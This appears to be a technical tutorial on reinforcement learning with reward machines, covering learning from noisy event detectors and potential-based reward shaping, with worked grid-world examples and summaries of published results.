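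The estimated error rates don't have to be exact, but overestimating them is riskier than underestimating them. On the six-object task with 5% flips, assuming half the true rate made no real difference. Assuming twice the true rate reduced success to 0% because the belief became too spread out to learn from.

### Learning a machine from noisy labels

Noise causes a further problem when the agent also has to learn the reward machine. Joint inference searches for a machine that explains every trace, so it would add states to explain false events. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which can leave some traces unexplained. Parać and colleagues extended it to neural-network policies and continuous environments in 2026.

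Prob-IRM converts each sensor report into a probability, as in the coffee example. It then samples ten possible traces from each episode, using each event's probability to decide whether to include it. More frequent traces get higher weights. A logic-based learner searches for the machine that minimizes the sum of its size and the weights of the traces it fails to explain. When the agent's beliefs at the end of episodes differ too much from the actual outcomes, the learner searches for a better machine.

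This comparison requires reliable outcomes. Parac and colleagues assume that the agent always knows whether an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for example because a person is supervising. Their method therefore handles noisy sensors during an episode, but not errors in judging whether the episode succeeded.

They describe the noise by "sensor confidence", the probability that a detected event is real, and test levels of 100%, 90% and 80%. The 80% level is less noisy than it sounds, because for an event that occurs on one square in 108, a sensor has to be right on about 99.8% of steps for 80% of its detections to be real.

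In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy. If the agent could start with either coffee or mail, both of those sensors were noisy. On the coffee task and the coffee-and-mail task, Prob-IRM matched agents with a correct handwritten reward machine at every noise level, although it took longer to converge. On the task of visiting four locations in order, it succeeded at the 100% and 90% levels but did worse at the 80% level because of one difficult set of maps. It also solved three water-world tasks at all three levels. A similar method that treated the sensor readings as correct learned all three office tasks without noise but did much worse with it. A recurrent network without a reward machine never solved the office tasks reliably.

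With sensors at 80% confidence, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, started to struggle at four and mostly failed at five. If every sensor has 80% confidence, a sampled trace includes all three real detections 51% of the time, but all five only 33% of the time. Learning the reward machine also took more computing for longer sequences. On the four-location task at 80% confidence, this learning took 27% of the training time on average and up to 75%.

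Parac and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, counting an event as real if its probability was high enough. With 80% sensors on the coffee task, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every event, so the agent learned no reward machine.

When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct handwritten one. Prob-IRM ends an episode once the belief that it is over reaches 50%. With the handwritten machine, noise shifted a little belief to the "finished" state at each step. This happened more slowly with the learned machine, so fewer episodes ended early. The learned machine suited the noisy sensors better, which doesn't make it a better description of the task.

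A harder test replaced the simulated sensors with simple trained classifiers. Their average F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. Neither Prob-IRM nor the handwritten machine reached full performance. A classifier that gets the same input on every visit to a square makes the same mistake there each time, so this test resembles the mug shelf case more closely than random noise does.

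Prob-IRM uses the independent update, and its training reward depends on changes in the belief. An agent could therefore earn reward by repeating a reading, as on the coffee square. Parac and colleagues acknowledge that the belief can inflate in this way but saw little practical effect in their experiments.

### Detectors without handwritten code

A designer can sometimes do without a separate detector. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) label the machine's edges with conditions on the observation. In the office grid, the edge for picking up coffee would have the condition "x = 3 and y = 6". In a continuous version, it could be "3 ≤ x < 4 and 6 ≤ y < 7". As in an ordinary reward machine, the conditions must leave exactly one next state for each observation.

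Their learning algorithm, QSRM, updates the Q-values for all machine states at once, as QRM does, and converges under the same assumptions as Q-learning. A second algorithm, LSRM, also learns the machine from rewards. The designer supplies either the possible conditions or just templates for them. In tests on discrete and continuous environments, these algorithms matched existing reward-machine methods and outperformed learners without a machine.

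Symbolic machines work well when the observation consists of meaningful numbers such as coordinates. They can't detect coffee in a camera image, because nobody can write a useful formula over individual pixels. Noisy coordinates would also cause false events near the edge of a region.

For images, the designer can train a detector from examples. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) learns to detect a fixed list of events from a limited set of labelled episodes. As Parac and Ardon describe it, the method also learns how close the agent is to causing each event, and rewards progress towards the next stage. For an edge that requires two events together, it uses the lower of the two closeness scores. This score can be misleading. In GeoGrid, an agent between a red circle and a green triangle is close to "red" and close to "triangle", but may be far from the red triangle.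 The method also updates the machine as if the detector were always right.

Parac and Ardon's RM-VLM replaces the human labels with labels from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Unlike ARM-FM's generated code, which could read the simulator's internal data, the vision-language model receives only images. Parac and Ardon used Gemma-4-31B and asked it about one event at a time, such as whether the agent is on a red object. Because querying it at every step of online training would take too much compute, they trained a small network to reproduce its answers.

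They checked the labels in GeoGrid, on a simulated robot arm, and in a 3D room where the agent picks up colored objects. Precision is the share of reported events that are real, and recall is the share of real events the model reports.

| Environment | How often an event is true | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid | 6.3% | 99.6% | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| Robot arm | 38.3% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 85.3% |
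| 3D room | 1.0% | 100.0% (rounded) | 99.0% | 97.0% |

Accuracy says little about rare events. In the 3D room, a detector that never reported anything would be 99% accurate.

Accuracy also varied widely between events, which the averages do not show. On the robot arm, the model was 99.3% accurate on whether a cube was in the drawer, but 74.6% on whether the drawer was open and 59.0% on whether the window was fully open. The small network removed nearly all the errors in GeoGrid, where precision rose from 94.5% to 100%. It was 58.3% accurate on whether the window was fully open, no better than the model it learned from. One would expect this if the GeoGrid errors were mostly random and the window errors mostly systematic, because a network can average out random errors but learns to repeat systematic ones.

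In GeoGrid and the 3D room, policies trained on these labels did about as well as policies trained on the true labels. The robot-arm results were more mixed:

| Robot-arm task | Reports taken as correct | Independent updating | Full belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
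| Put cube in drawer, open window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

The full belief made up for poor labels on every task except closing and locking. Parac and Ardon attribute this exception to the difficulty of detecting a closed drawer and window. Part of the full belief's advantage came from a more detailed machine, which recorded, for instance, that the drawer has to be unlocked before it can open. The two simpler methods used machines without these extra states.

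The results also depended on the learning algorithm. All the results in this table come from implicit Q-learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. With flow Q-learning and the same labels, the success rate on closing and locking rose from 53% to 92%, but performance on the two cube tasks got worse. Label accuracy alone therefore doesn't predict how good the policy will be.

Using the vision-language model to detect single events worked much better than using it to judge the whole task. RM-VLM, which detects events, beat two whole-task methods on all 12 tasks. When the agent had to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order, RM-VLM succeeded every time, while the other two methods succeeded 31% and 14% of the time.

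RM-VLM agents earn rewards for false events, but these experiments only weakly tested whether the agents would seek out such events. An agent that learns from recorded episodes can't explore to find new detector errors, and the one online test was in GeoGrid, where the small network made almost no errors. Parac and Ardon also used true success rates to pick the best version of each policy during training. A designer who has only the detector's reports can't do this, and might instead pick a policy that produces false events.

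## Adding shaping rewards without changing the best policy

The simplest shaping reward is a bonus for every step in the right direction. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave their agent this kind of bonus, and the agent ended up riding its simulated bicycle in circles. The goal was 1,000 meters from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024), and separate neural networks handled balance and steering.

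In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. Klassen's slides on shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their account of the result. The agent circled its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 meters, earning the reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and losing nothing on the rest. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

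A small grid is enough to reproduce the failure. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, 0.1 for each step towards it and nothing for a step away, with γ = 0.99. Stepping forward and back forever earns

0.1 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03

An agent next to the goal gets a return of 1.1 if it steps in, or 0.99 × 5.03 ≈ 4.97 if it steps back and keeps moving back and forth. So the best policy under this reward is to walk up to the goal and never enter it.

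A smaller bonus might fix this. At γ = 0.99, entering the goal becomes the better choice once the bonus is below about 0.02. At γ = 0.999, the bonus has to be below about 0.002, so a bonus that works in one experiment can fail in another with a higher γ. A penalty for each step doesn't necessarily help either. In one of Klassen's undiscounted examples, each ordinary move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and moving in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 together, so repeating them enough times earns more than reaching the goal.

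Some designers add a rule against collecting the same bonus twice. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent moves between street-level panoramas and earns early rewards once it is within 200 meters of its goal. A panorama 150 meters away, for example, gives half the goal reward. Each panorama gives its reward only once, and only if the agent is getting closer. This stops the agent from circling the goal to collect rewards, but the agent can still earn slightly more on a longer path than on a shorter one.

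### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids all of these problems. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which can be any function of the state, and adds the following shaping reward to the task reward on every step from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that every policy that is optimal with this shaping reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

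To see why, take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, and add up its discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second also adds γ²Φ(s₂), which the third subtracts, and so on, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to 0 as T grows, and the total is −Φ(s₀).

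The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. Shaping therefore raises or lowers the returns of all policies by the same amount, and their order stays the same. The argument works from any state, which gives a simple relation between the Q-values with shaping, Q′, and those without:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that the relation holds for every policy, not only optimal ones. A policy whose return is 0.01 below optimal without shaping is therefore still 0.01 below optimal with it. This matters because most training runs stop at a policy that is good but not optimal.

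In the grid example, suppose the agent starts 10 steps from the goal and Φ is −0.1 times the distance to the goal. A step forward gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−0.9) + 1 = 0.109, and the step back gives 0.99 × (−1) + 0.9 = −0.09. The round trip still has a small positive return, 0.109 − 0.99 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02, but repeating it forever yields only 1 in total, which is −Φ(s₀). Walking straight to the goal yields the same 1 in shaping rewards, plus 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.914 for arriving. A loop with a positive shaping return is therefore not necessarily a flaw.

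The guarantee doesn't require a sensible potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this, since a model's estimate of how close an image is to the goal may be wrong. Suppose a designer of the coffee task sets the potential to 0 before the agent has coffee and 2 afterwards, although a delivery is worth only 1. With γ = 0.9, fetching the coffee pays 1.8, each further step with it costs 0.2, and the delivery pays 1 − 2 = −1. It looks as if the agent should keep the coffee. But the four-move route returns

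1.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.81 × 0.2 − 0.729 × 1 = 0.729

which is what it earned without shaping. Keeping the coffee forever returns 1.8 − 1.8 = 0.

The shaping reward must use the same γ as the learner. If the designer left γ out and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent would get a reward of 2 for fetching the coffee and no penalty for holding it. It would get 2 in total by keeping the coffee and less than 2 by delivering it, so it would never deliver it.

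The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy, but not that the agent will find it quickly. A bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, according to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026). The proof assumes a fixed potential that depends only on the state. Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time, but according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), one method for making potentials depend on actions can alter the best policy.

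### What "necessary" means

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary, in the sense that for every other bonus there is some environment and task reward in which it can lead to a suboptimal policy. The proof does not rule out that such a bonus preserves the best policy in a particular environment. But a designer who assumes nothing about the environment can rely only on potential-based bonuses, apart from harmless changes such as multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant.

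For example, the bonus of 0.1 per forward step isn't potential-based, but going straight to the goal is still the best policy in a corridor where the agent can move forward or wait but can't go back. The agent can collect each bonus only once, and waiting only delays the rewards. If the agent could turn around, the same bonus would make it go back and forth forever.

A bonus that isn't potential-based can make the agent choose the worse of two routes. Suppose both routes take k steps from the same start to the same end. Potential-based shaping adds γᵏΦ(end) − Φ(start) to the return of each, so it doesn't change which has the higher return. If another bonus adds 0.02 more to the first route than to the second, the agent will prefer the first in any environment where the second has a task return 0.01 higher. When γ is below 1, every bonus that isn't potential-based adds different amounts to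 some pair of routes like this, provided that the environment allows both.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) applies this result to bonuses written by language models. Its generated rewards are not differences of potentials, so they are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Giving a milestone bonus only once prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which route is best. Bonuses earned on every step are riskier because they can favor longer episodes.

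For a reward machine, the designer can avoid these loops by assigning each stage a number, called a potential, and calculating the rewards on the edges from these potentials. The generated machine for the robot arm let the arm gain reward by repeatedly grasping and dropping an object. If the designer had given its three stages potentials of 0, 0.2 and 0.6, the penalty for dropping the object would have been 0.6 instead of 0.4, ignoring the discount, and the loop would have earned nothing.

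### Where episodes end

In an episodic task, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish. The agent's actions affect where and when the episode ends, so this term can change which policy is best.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two terminal states. From a state with a potential of 0, the agent can move to g₁, which has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or to g₂, which has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Moving to g₂ is better. But with shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for moving to g₁ and 100 + 10γ for moving to g₂, so it prefers g₁ whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 for g₁ and 109 for g₂.

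Grześ solves this by setting Φ to 0 in the state where an episode stops. The two moves then earn 0 and 100, as they did originally.

Two weaker rules do not work. Ng and colleagues required that actions taken in a goal state earn no shaping reward, but the agent takes no actions there, so the rule does not restrict the goal's potential. Grześ proposed in his doctoral thesis that the shaping reward be dropped on the last step, but he later pointed out that the potentials of the states just before the end can cause the same problem.

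For example, suppose there is one more state before each terminal state, with a potential of 1,000 on the way to g₁ and 10 on the way to g₂. At γ = 0.9, with no shaping on the last step, the agent earns 900 on the route to g₁ and 9 + 90 = 99 on the route to g₂. Setting the terminal potential to 0 instead gives the last step to g₁ a shaping reward of −1,000. This cancels the shaping reward the agent earned earlier, so the total for that route becomes 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0.

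The same mistake is easy to make in the coffee task. Suppose the potential is 0 before the agent has coffee and 0.5 afterwards, and the programmer forgets to set it to 0 when the episode ends. The coffee machine is one step away, with a decoration next to it, and the quickest delivery takes 14 steps. With γ = 0.9, fetching the coffee and then breaking the decoration gives a return of 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.405. Delivering the coffee gives about 0.369, so the agent breaks the decoration. With a terminal potential of 0, the returns are 0 for breaking the decoration and about 0.254 for delivering the coffee, so the agent delivers it.

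A nonzero terminal potential is harmless if it adds the same amount to every policy's return. In Klassen's example, the potential rises from 0 at the start to 9 at the goal. There is only one terminal state, every policy eventually reaches it, and there is no discounting, so shaping adds 9 to every return. If the designer adds a second way for the episode to end or a discount below 1, the added amount is no longer the same for every policy, so it is safer to set the potential to 0 at every terminal state.

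Grześ's rule also applies when a time limit ends the episode. The agent can then finish in almost any state, and the rule covers whichever state that is. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that continue past it. Without this correction, the error depends on the discount and the length of the episode. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) uses a limit of 324 steps with γ = 0.99, so the leftover term is at most 0.99³²⁴, or about 4%, of the largest potential. With a limit of 10 steps, it could be about 90%.

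The exception is learners that treat a time limit as an interruption and add their estimate of what the agent would have earned afterwards. Because of the relation between Q′ and Q, that estimate already contains −Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover term. Setting the potential to 0 as well would introduce an error.

With several agents, a nonzero terminal potential can create a new Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Grześ uses a two-step game in which the first agent starts by choosing between two branches. On one, both agents earn 9 whatever they do. On the other, they earn 10 if their next actions match and lose 10 if they don't. Losing 10 is never an equilibrium outcome in the original game, because the first agent could take the other branch and earn 9. But if this outcome has a potential of 21 and there is no discounting,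 it is worth −10 + 21 = 11, and neither agent has a reason to change. Setting the terminal potential to 0 removes the false equilibrium.

### A potential computed from the coffee machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute a potential from the reward machine, so the designer doesn't have to invent one. They first published the method with Camacho in 2019. They treat the machine as a tiny decision process in which the agent can make any event happen on the next step. Value iteration, which applies the Bellman optimality equation repeatedly until the values stop changing, then gives each stage a value v.

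For the coffee machine with γ = 0.9, all values start at 0, and the end state's value stays 0. In the first pass, v(u₁) becomes 1 because the agent can deliver the coffee it already has. In the second pass, v(u₀) becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 because the agent can fetch coffee and then deliver it. A third pass changes nothing.

The designer can now use either v or −v as the potential. The choice of −v seems the wrong way round, since it gives −0.9 before coffee and −1 afterwards, and that makes it a good test of the theorem. While the agent waits without coffee, each step pays 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09. Fetching the coffee pays 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0. Breaking a decoration at the start pays 0 + 0.9 = 0.9, because the terminal potential is 0. These are all the shaping rewards, next to those for the opposite sign:

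| Step | Task reward | Shaping reward, Φ = −v | Shaping reward, Φ = v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait or walk without coffee | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Fetch coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Wait or walk with coffee | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Break a decoration with coffee | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Deliver coffee | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With Φ = −v, the rewards seem to encourage everything except fetching coffee. An agent that only wanted the largest immediate reward would break a decoration on its first step. But an agent that waits forever earns 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, which is exactly what it would earn by breaking a decoration at once. On the four-move delivery route from (4, 6), the agent fetches the coffee, takes two steps with it and delivers it, for

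0 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.729 × 2 = 1.629

Here are the returns of five ways to behave, supposing there is a decoration within reach:

| Behavior | Task reward only | With Φ = −v | With Φ = v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait forever without coffee | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Break a decoration on the first step | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Fetch coffee, then break a decoration | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Deliver after visiting the office first (8 moves) | 0.478 | 1.378 | −0.422 |
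| Deliver directly (4 moves) | 0.729 | 1.629 | −0.171 |

Shaping adds 0.9 to every return in one case and subtracts 0.9 in the other, so the order is the same in all three columns. In each column, the return for direct delivery is 0.729 higher than the return for waiting.

With Φ = v, the individual rewards look much more reasonable. Waiting gets a small negative reward, breaking a decoration gets a large negative reward, and the delivery gets 1 − 1 = 0. In each stage of the machine, the best step has a total reward of 0 and every other step has a negative total. Both signs of Φ still give the same best policy, although learning may be faster with one than the other, depending partly on the initial Q-values.

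The table also shows that shaping can't break ties in the original task. Waiting forever and breaking a decoration both return 0 there, and they remain tied with either sign. The penalty of 0.9 for breaking a decoration doesn't teach the agent to prefer waiting, because waiting adds up to the same penalty in the long run. A designer who thinks broken decorations are worse than missing coffee has to include that preference in the task reward.

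### Reading the rewards during training

The total reward for an episode can be misleading, as single rewards can. Training graphs often show the plain sum of rewards, without the discount, and that sum does not telescope. With Φ = −v, an agent that stands still for 100 steps collects 100 × 0.09 = 9, while an agent that delivers the coffee in four moves collects 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 2 = 2.2. Waiting would therefore look about four times better than delivery on the graph.

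*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* splits the shaping reward into two parts that account for this:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The undiscounted sum of the first part depends only on the first and last states. The second part adds a small amount at each step where the potential is negative and subtracts a small amount where it is positive. With γ = 0.99 and a potential that never falls below −1, the second part can add at most 3.24 over a 324-step episode. A designer should plot the task reward separately to see whether the agent is improving at the task.

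The same work has a navigation example in which a fatal step earns a larger shaping reward than a good one. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and the potential is −d/D, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal and D is that distance from the start. Halfway to the goal, the best possible step forward earns a shaping reward of 0.12. Stepping into the lava earns 0.5, because the episode ends and the potential jumps from −0.5 to 0. But the discounted shaping total is −Φ(s₀) = 1 whether the episode ends in lava or at the goal, so only the task reward distinguishes the two outcomes.

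The designer can change these rewards by adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state. Each ordinary step then gives c(1 − γ) less reward, and the last step gives c less. With c = 1, stepping into the lava halfway gives −0.5 instead of 0.5, reaching the goal gives 1 less, and each ordinary step gives 0.01 less. The discounted total of any completed episode falls by exactly 1, so the order of the policies stays the same.

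Whatever its sign, a potential computed from the machine alone depends only on the stage, so a step towards the coffee machine earns the same shaping reward as a step away from it. Fetching coffee also earns a shaping reward of exactly 0, since v(u₀) = 0.9 × v(u₁). Potentials of 0 in u₀ and 0.5 in u₁ would reward the pickup. They also produce the alternative reward machine for the coffee task that no observer of the expert could distinguish from the original. To reward each step in the right direction, the designer can make the potential depend on both parts of the product state, for instance on the distance to the coffee machine in u₀ and to the office in u₁. The theorem still applies, because the product states form an ordinary decision process.

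The guarantee applies to the reward the program computes, even where that reward is wrong. If a detector mistakes a shelf of empty mugs for coffee, and the resulting reward makes going to the shelf the best policy, that policy is still the best after shaping, and a good potential may only help the agent find the shelf sooner.

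## When shaping speeds up learning and when it does not

The shaping theorem is about the returns of fixed policies. An agent in training has only estimates of those returns, most of them wrong at first, and it uses them to decide where to explore. A potential can therefore leave the best policy unchanged and still make the agent spend most of its training in the wrong part of the environment.

### A potential is a starting guess

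*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values. One learner starts from Q₀(s, a) and receives both the task reward and the shaping reward. Another starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the potential, and receives only the task reward. If both go through the same steps, each update changes their Q-values by the same amount.

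The proof is short. If the unshaped learner's values equal the shaped learner's values Q plus Φ, the error in its update is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)] = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Φ(s′) can be moved outside the maximum because it is the same for every next action. The right-hand side is the shaped learner's error, so the tables still differ by exactly Φ after the update.

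In the coffee task, take a potential of 0 before the agent has coffee and 0.5 afterwards, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The first update for each kind of step looks like this:

| Step | With shaping, starting from 0 | Without shaping, starting from 0 or 0.5 | Change in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch coffee | 0 to 0.225 | 0 to 0.225 | +0.225 |
| Walk with coffee | 0 to −0.025 | 0.5 to 0.475 | −0.025 |
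| Deliver coffee | 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 | +0.25 |

The learners also behave identically if they choose actions using only the differences between Q-values, as greedy and ε-greedy agents do. Under other rules, they can behave differently. For example, if two actions have Q-values of 1 and 2, an agent that picks actions with probability proportional to their Q-values takes the better one two times in three, but only 12 times in 23 if both values rise by 10.

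Wiewiora extends the result to related algorithms such as Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning. The result requires a fixed potential, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks. With a table, the designer can skip the shaping reward and add the potential to the initial values instead. With continuous states, shaping may still be useful, because the potential can be any function of the state, including one that the learner's representation can't express.

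A bad potential is therefore a bad starting guess, which the learner has to correct through experience. Wiewiora draws on Koenig and Simmons's work to show that an agent may need exponential time to find the goal even once if its initial values are too low, while polynomial time is enough if they are too high and the environment is deterministic.

This explains why the ideal potential failed in two of Müller and Kudenko's runs on the 25 × 25 grid. Shaping with the true state values was equivalent to starting from those values when the Q-values started at 0, but to starting 1 too high or 1 too low in every state when they started at 1 or −1. Even the run that started at 0 took a long time to settle, because untried actions had the same value as actions the agent already knew to be best. Müller and Kudenko argue that the Q-values should ideally start slightly below 0, so that an optimal action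 stands out as soon as the agent tries it.

There is much less theory about learning speed than about preserving the best policy, and Bahrpeyma describes the theory about speed as limited to particular constructions. For example, *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta et al., 2022) analyzes a learner that starts with approximate state values, correct to within a known factor. The learner uses these values to scale its exploration bonuses and cap its optimistic estimates, so it can avoid exploring states that can't be worth visiting. This result doesn't carry over to a learner that just adds a potential-based reward and explores with ε-greedy.

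### Adding a constant to the potential

Adding a constant to every non-terminal potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can determine whether the agent learns at all. Müller and Kudenko explain this through the first update of each Q-value. If all Q-values start at Q_init, this update raises an action's value when its shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q_init and lowers it when the reward is below. The designer wants the update to raise the values of steps towards a higher potential and lower the rest.

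Suppose an ordinary step has the task reward r. Müller and Kudenko correct for both r and the initial values by raising the shaped reward of each ordinary step by

b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r

To do this, the designer adds −b/(1 − γ) to every non-terminal potential. With γ = 0.95, r = 0 and initial values of 1, b is 0.05 and the added constant is −1, which cancels the initial values. With r = −1 and initial values of 0, b is 1 and the constant is −20. This is the return of an agent that never finishes, so the potential amounts to an initial guess that the agent will never finish.

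They tested this with a nearly perfect potential, the distance to the goal, on a grid where episodes lasted at most 250 steps. With a reward only at the goal, the agent learned the best policy within 250,000 steps only when b matched the initial values. With the other choices of b, it did not improve in that time.

With a reward of −1 per step and the right constant, −20, some of the five runs converged quickly and others didn't converge at all. The constant caused this because terminal potentials must stay at 0, so ending an episode anywhere, including at the time limit, gave the agent a shaping reward of around 20. Some agents kept returning to the place where time had once run out. A learner that treats the time limit as an interruption should avoid this problem.

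Müller and Kudenko also trained deep Q-networks on two standard control tasks, with ten runs per setting. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright. It learned faster than without shaping when b was 0 or negative and failed when b was positive. With γ = 0.99 and b = 1, for example, the constant is −100, so the agent gains about 100 by dropping the pole. In Mountain Car, the agent receives −1 for every step until the car reaches the top of a hill. It solved this task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and b = 1 gave the best policies. The formula predicts b = 1 if the network's initial outputs are close to 0.

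The same reasoning explains why the step penalty of Koenig and Simmons helps exploration. With γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 from the reward of every step before the last is equivalent to starting every Q-value 10 higher. The equivalence fails on the last step of an episode, where a potential of 10 would subtract 10 instead of 1. A plain step penalty can therefore change the best policy when the agent can choose to end the episode early.

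A constant can't fix every problem. With a positive potential, a small step forward can still earn a negative shaping reward, because discounting takes away more than the progress adds. Suppose the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the 48 steps across a 25 × 25 grid, with γ = 0.95. A step forward earns 0.95/48 − 0.05Φ, which turns negative once the agent is about 40% of the way across. Müller and Kudenko therefore make the potential grow exponentially. Each step forward then multiplies the potential by a fixed factor, so its shaping reward has the same sign everywhere.

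### Mixed results with reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested shaping with the potential they compute from the reward machine. On the grids, it helped CRM and Q-learning but hurt the hierarchical method. In the water world with ten tasks, it lowered every method's score.

This potential has only one value per stage, so its main effect on a Q-table is to raise or lower the starting values of whole stages. In the office, the Q-values started at 2. Without shaping, the first delivery lowers the value of the move that made it from 2 to 1.5, while untried moves stay at 2.

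If the potential is −v, the starting values are equivalent to 1.1 without coffee and 1 with it. The value of a delivery then stays at 1 after the first one, while the value of an ordinary step with coffee falls to 0.95, so the agent repeats the delivery sooner. If the potential is +v, the starting values are equivalent to 2.9 and 3, and the agent takes even longer to learn that a delivery is worth only 1. The gain on the grids could therefore come from correcting starting values that were too high.

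The same potential would do harm if the values started near 0, as the outputs of an untrained neural network often do. With −v, the starting values would be equivalent to −0.9 and −1. Breaking a decoration ends the episode with a return of 0, so it would look better than any ordinary step. In the strict water-world tasks, touching a ball of the wrong color also ends the episode, so an agent could learn early in training to do this on purpose. Another possible cause is that a single network had to learn a different level of values for every stage of ten tasks.

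Shaping causes a different problem in the hierarchical method. Each option's episode ends when the stage changes, but the new stage's potential isn't 0, which breaks Grześ's rule that the potential must be 0 at the end of an episode. If an option takes k steps from u to v, its shaping rewards add up to γᵏΦ(v) − Φ(u), so the total depends on how long the option takes. Suppose γ is 0.9, the option for fetching coffee gets a bonus of 1, and the potential is −v, which is −1 at the new stage. Shaping then shrinks the part of the return that depends on speed from 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ to 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ − 0.9ᵏ, a tenth of its former size, so the option has much less incentive to finish quickly.

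A designer can check these explanations with two simple experiments. On a grid, an unshaped learner that starts from Q₀ + Φ should produce the same learning curves as the shaped one, which would confirm that the starting values are responsible. For the hierarchical method, the designer can remove the shaping reward from the options and keep it for the high-level policy, whose updates continue after the stage change.

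### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on, for example by using the agent's own value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the best policy survives if the shaping reward is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where Φₜ is the potential at the time the agent arrived in s, and Φₜ₊₁ is the potential when it arrives in s′. The usual conditions on bounds and terminal potentials still apply.

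The times matter because the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state must be the one used when it arrived. Suppose the agent enters a state with a potential of 0.5, and the program raises this potential to 0.8 before the agent leaves. The program must still subtract 0.5. If it subtracts 0.8, the agent loses an extra 0.3 for having visited the state. Since a learned potential tends to rise in states that turn out to be promising, this mistake discourages the agent from visiting them.

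Replay buffers make the timing harder, because the learner trains on steps from many times. If the program doesn't update the stored rewards, the agent may compare an action it tried when Φ(s) was 0.5 with another it tried when Φ(s) was 0.8. The second looks 0.3 worse only because Φ(s) changed. Updating only the arrival term is no better, because the terms then no longer cancel, as Bahrpeyma points out.

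The program can instead recompute both terms with the current potential whenever it changes. Between changes, the agent learns with an ordinary fixed potential. But each change shifts the correct Q-values. If Φ(s) rises by 0.3, the correct value of every action in s falls by 0.3, and the network has to relearn these values even though the best action is the same. Frequent changes can therefore slow learning.

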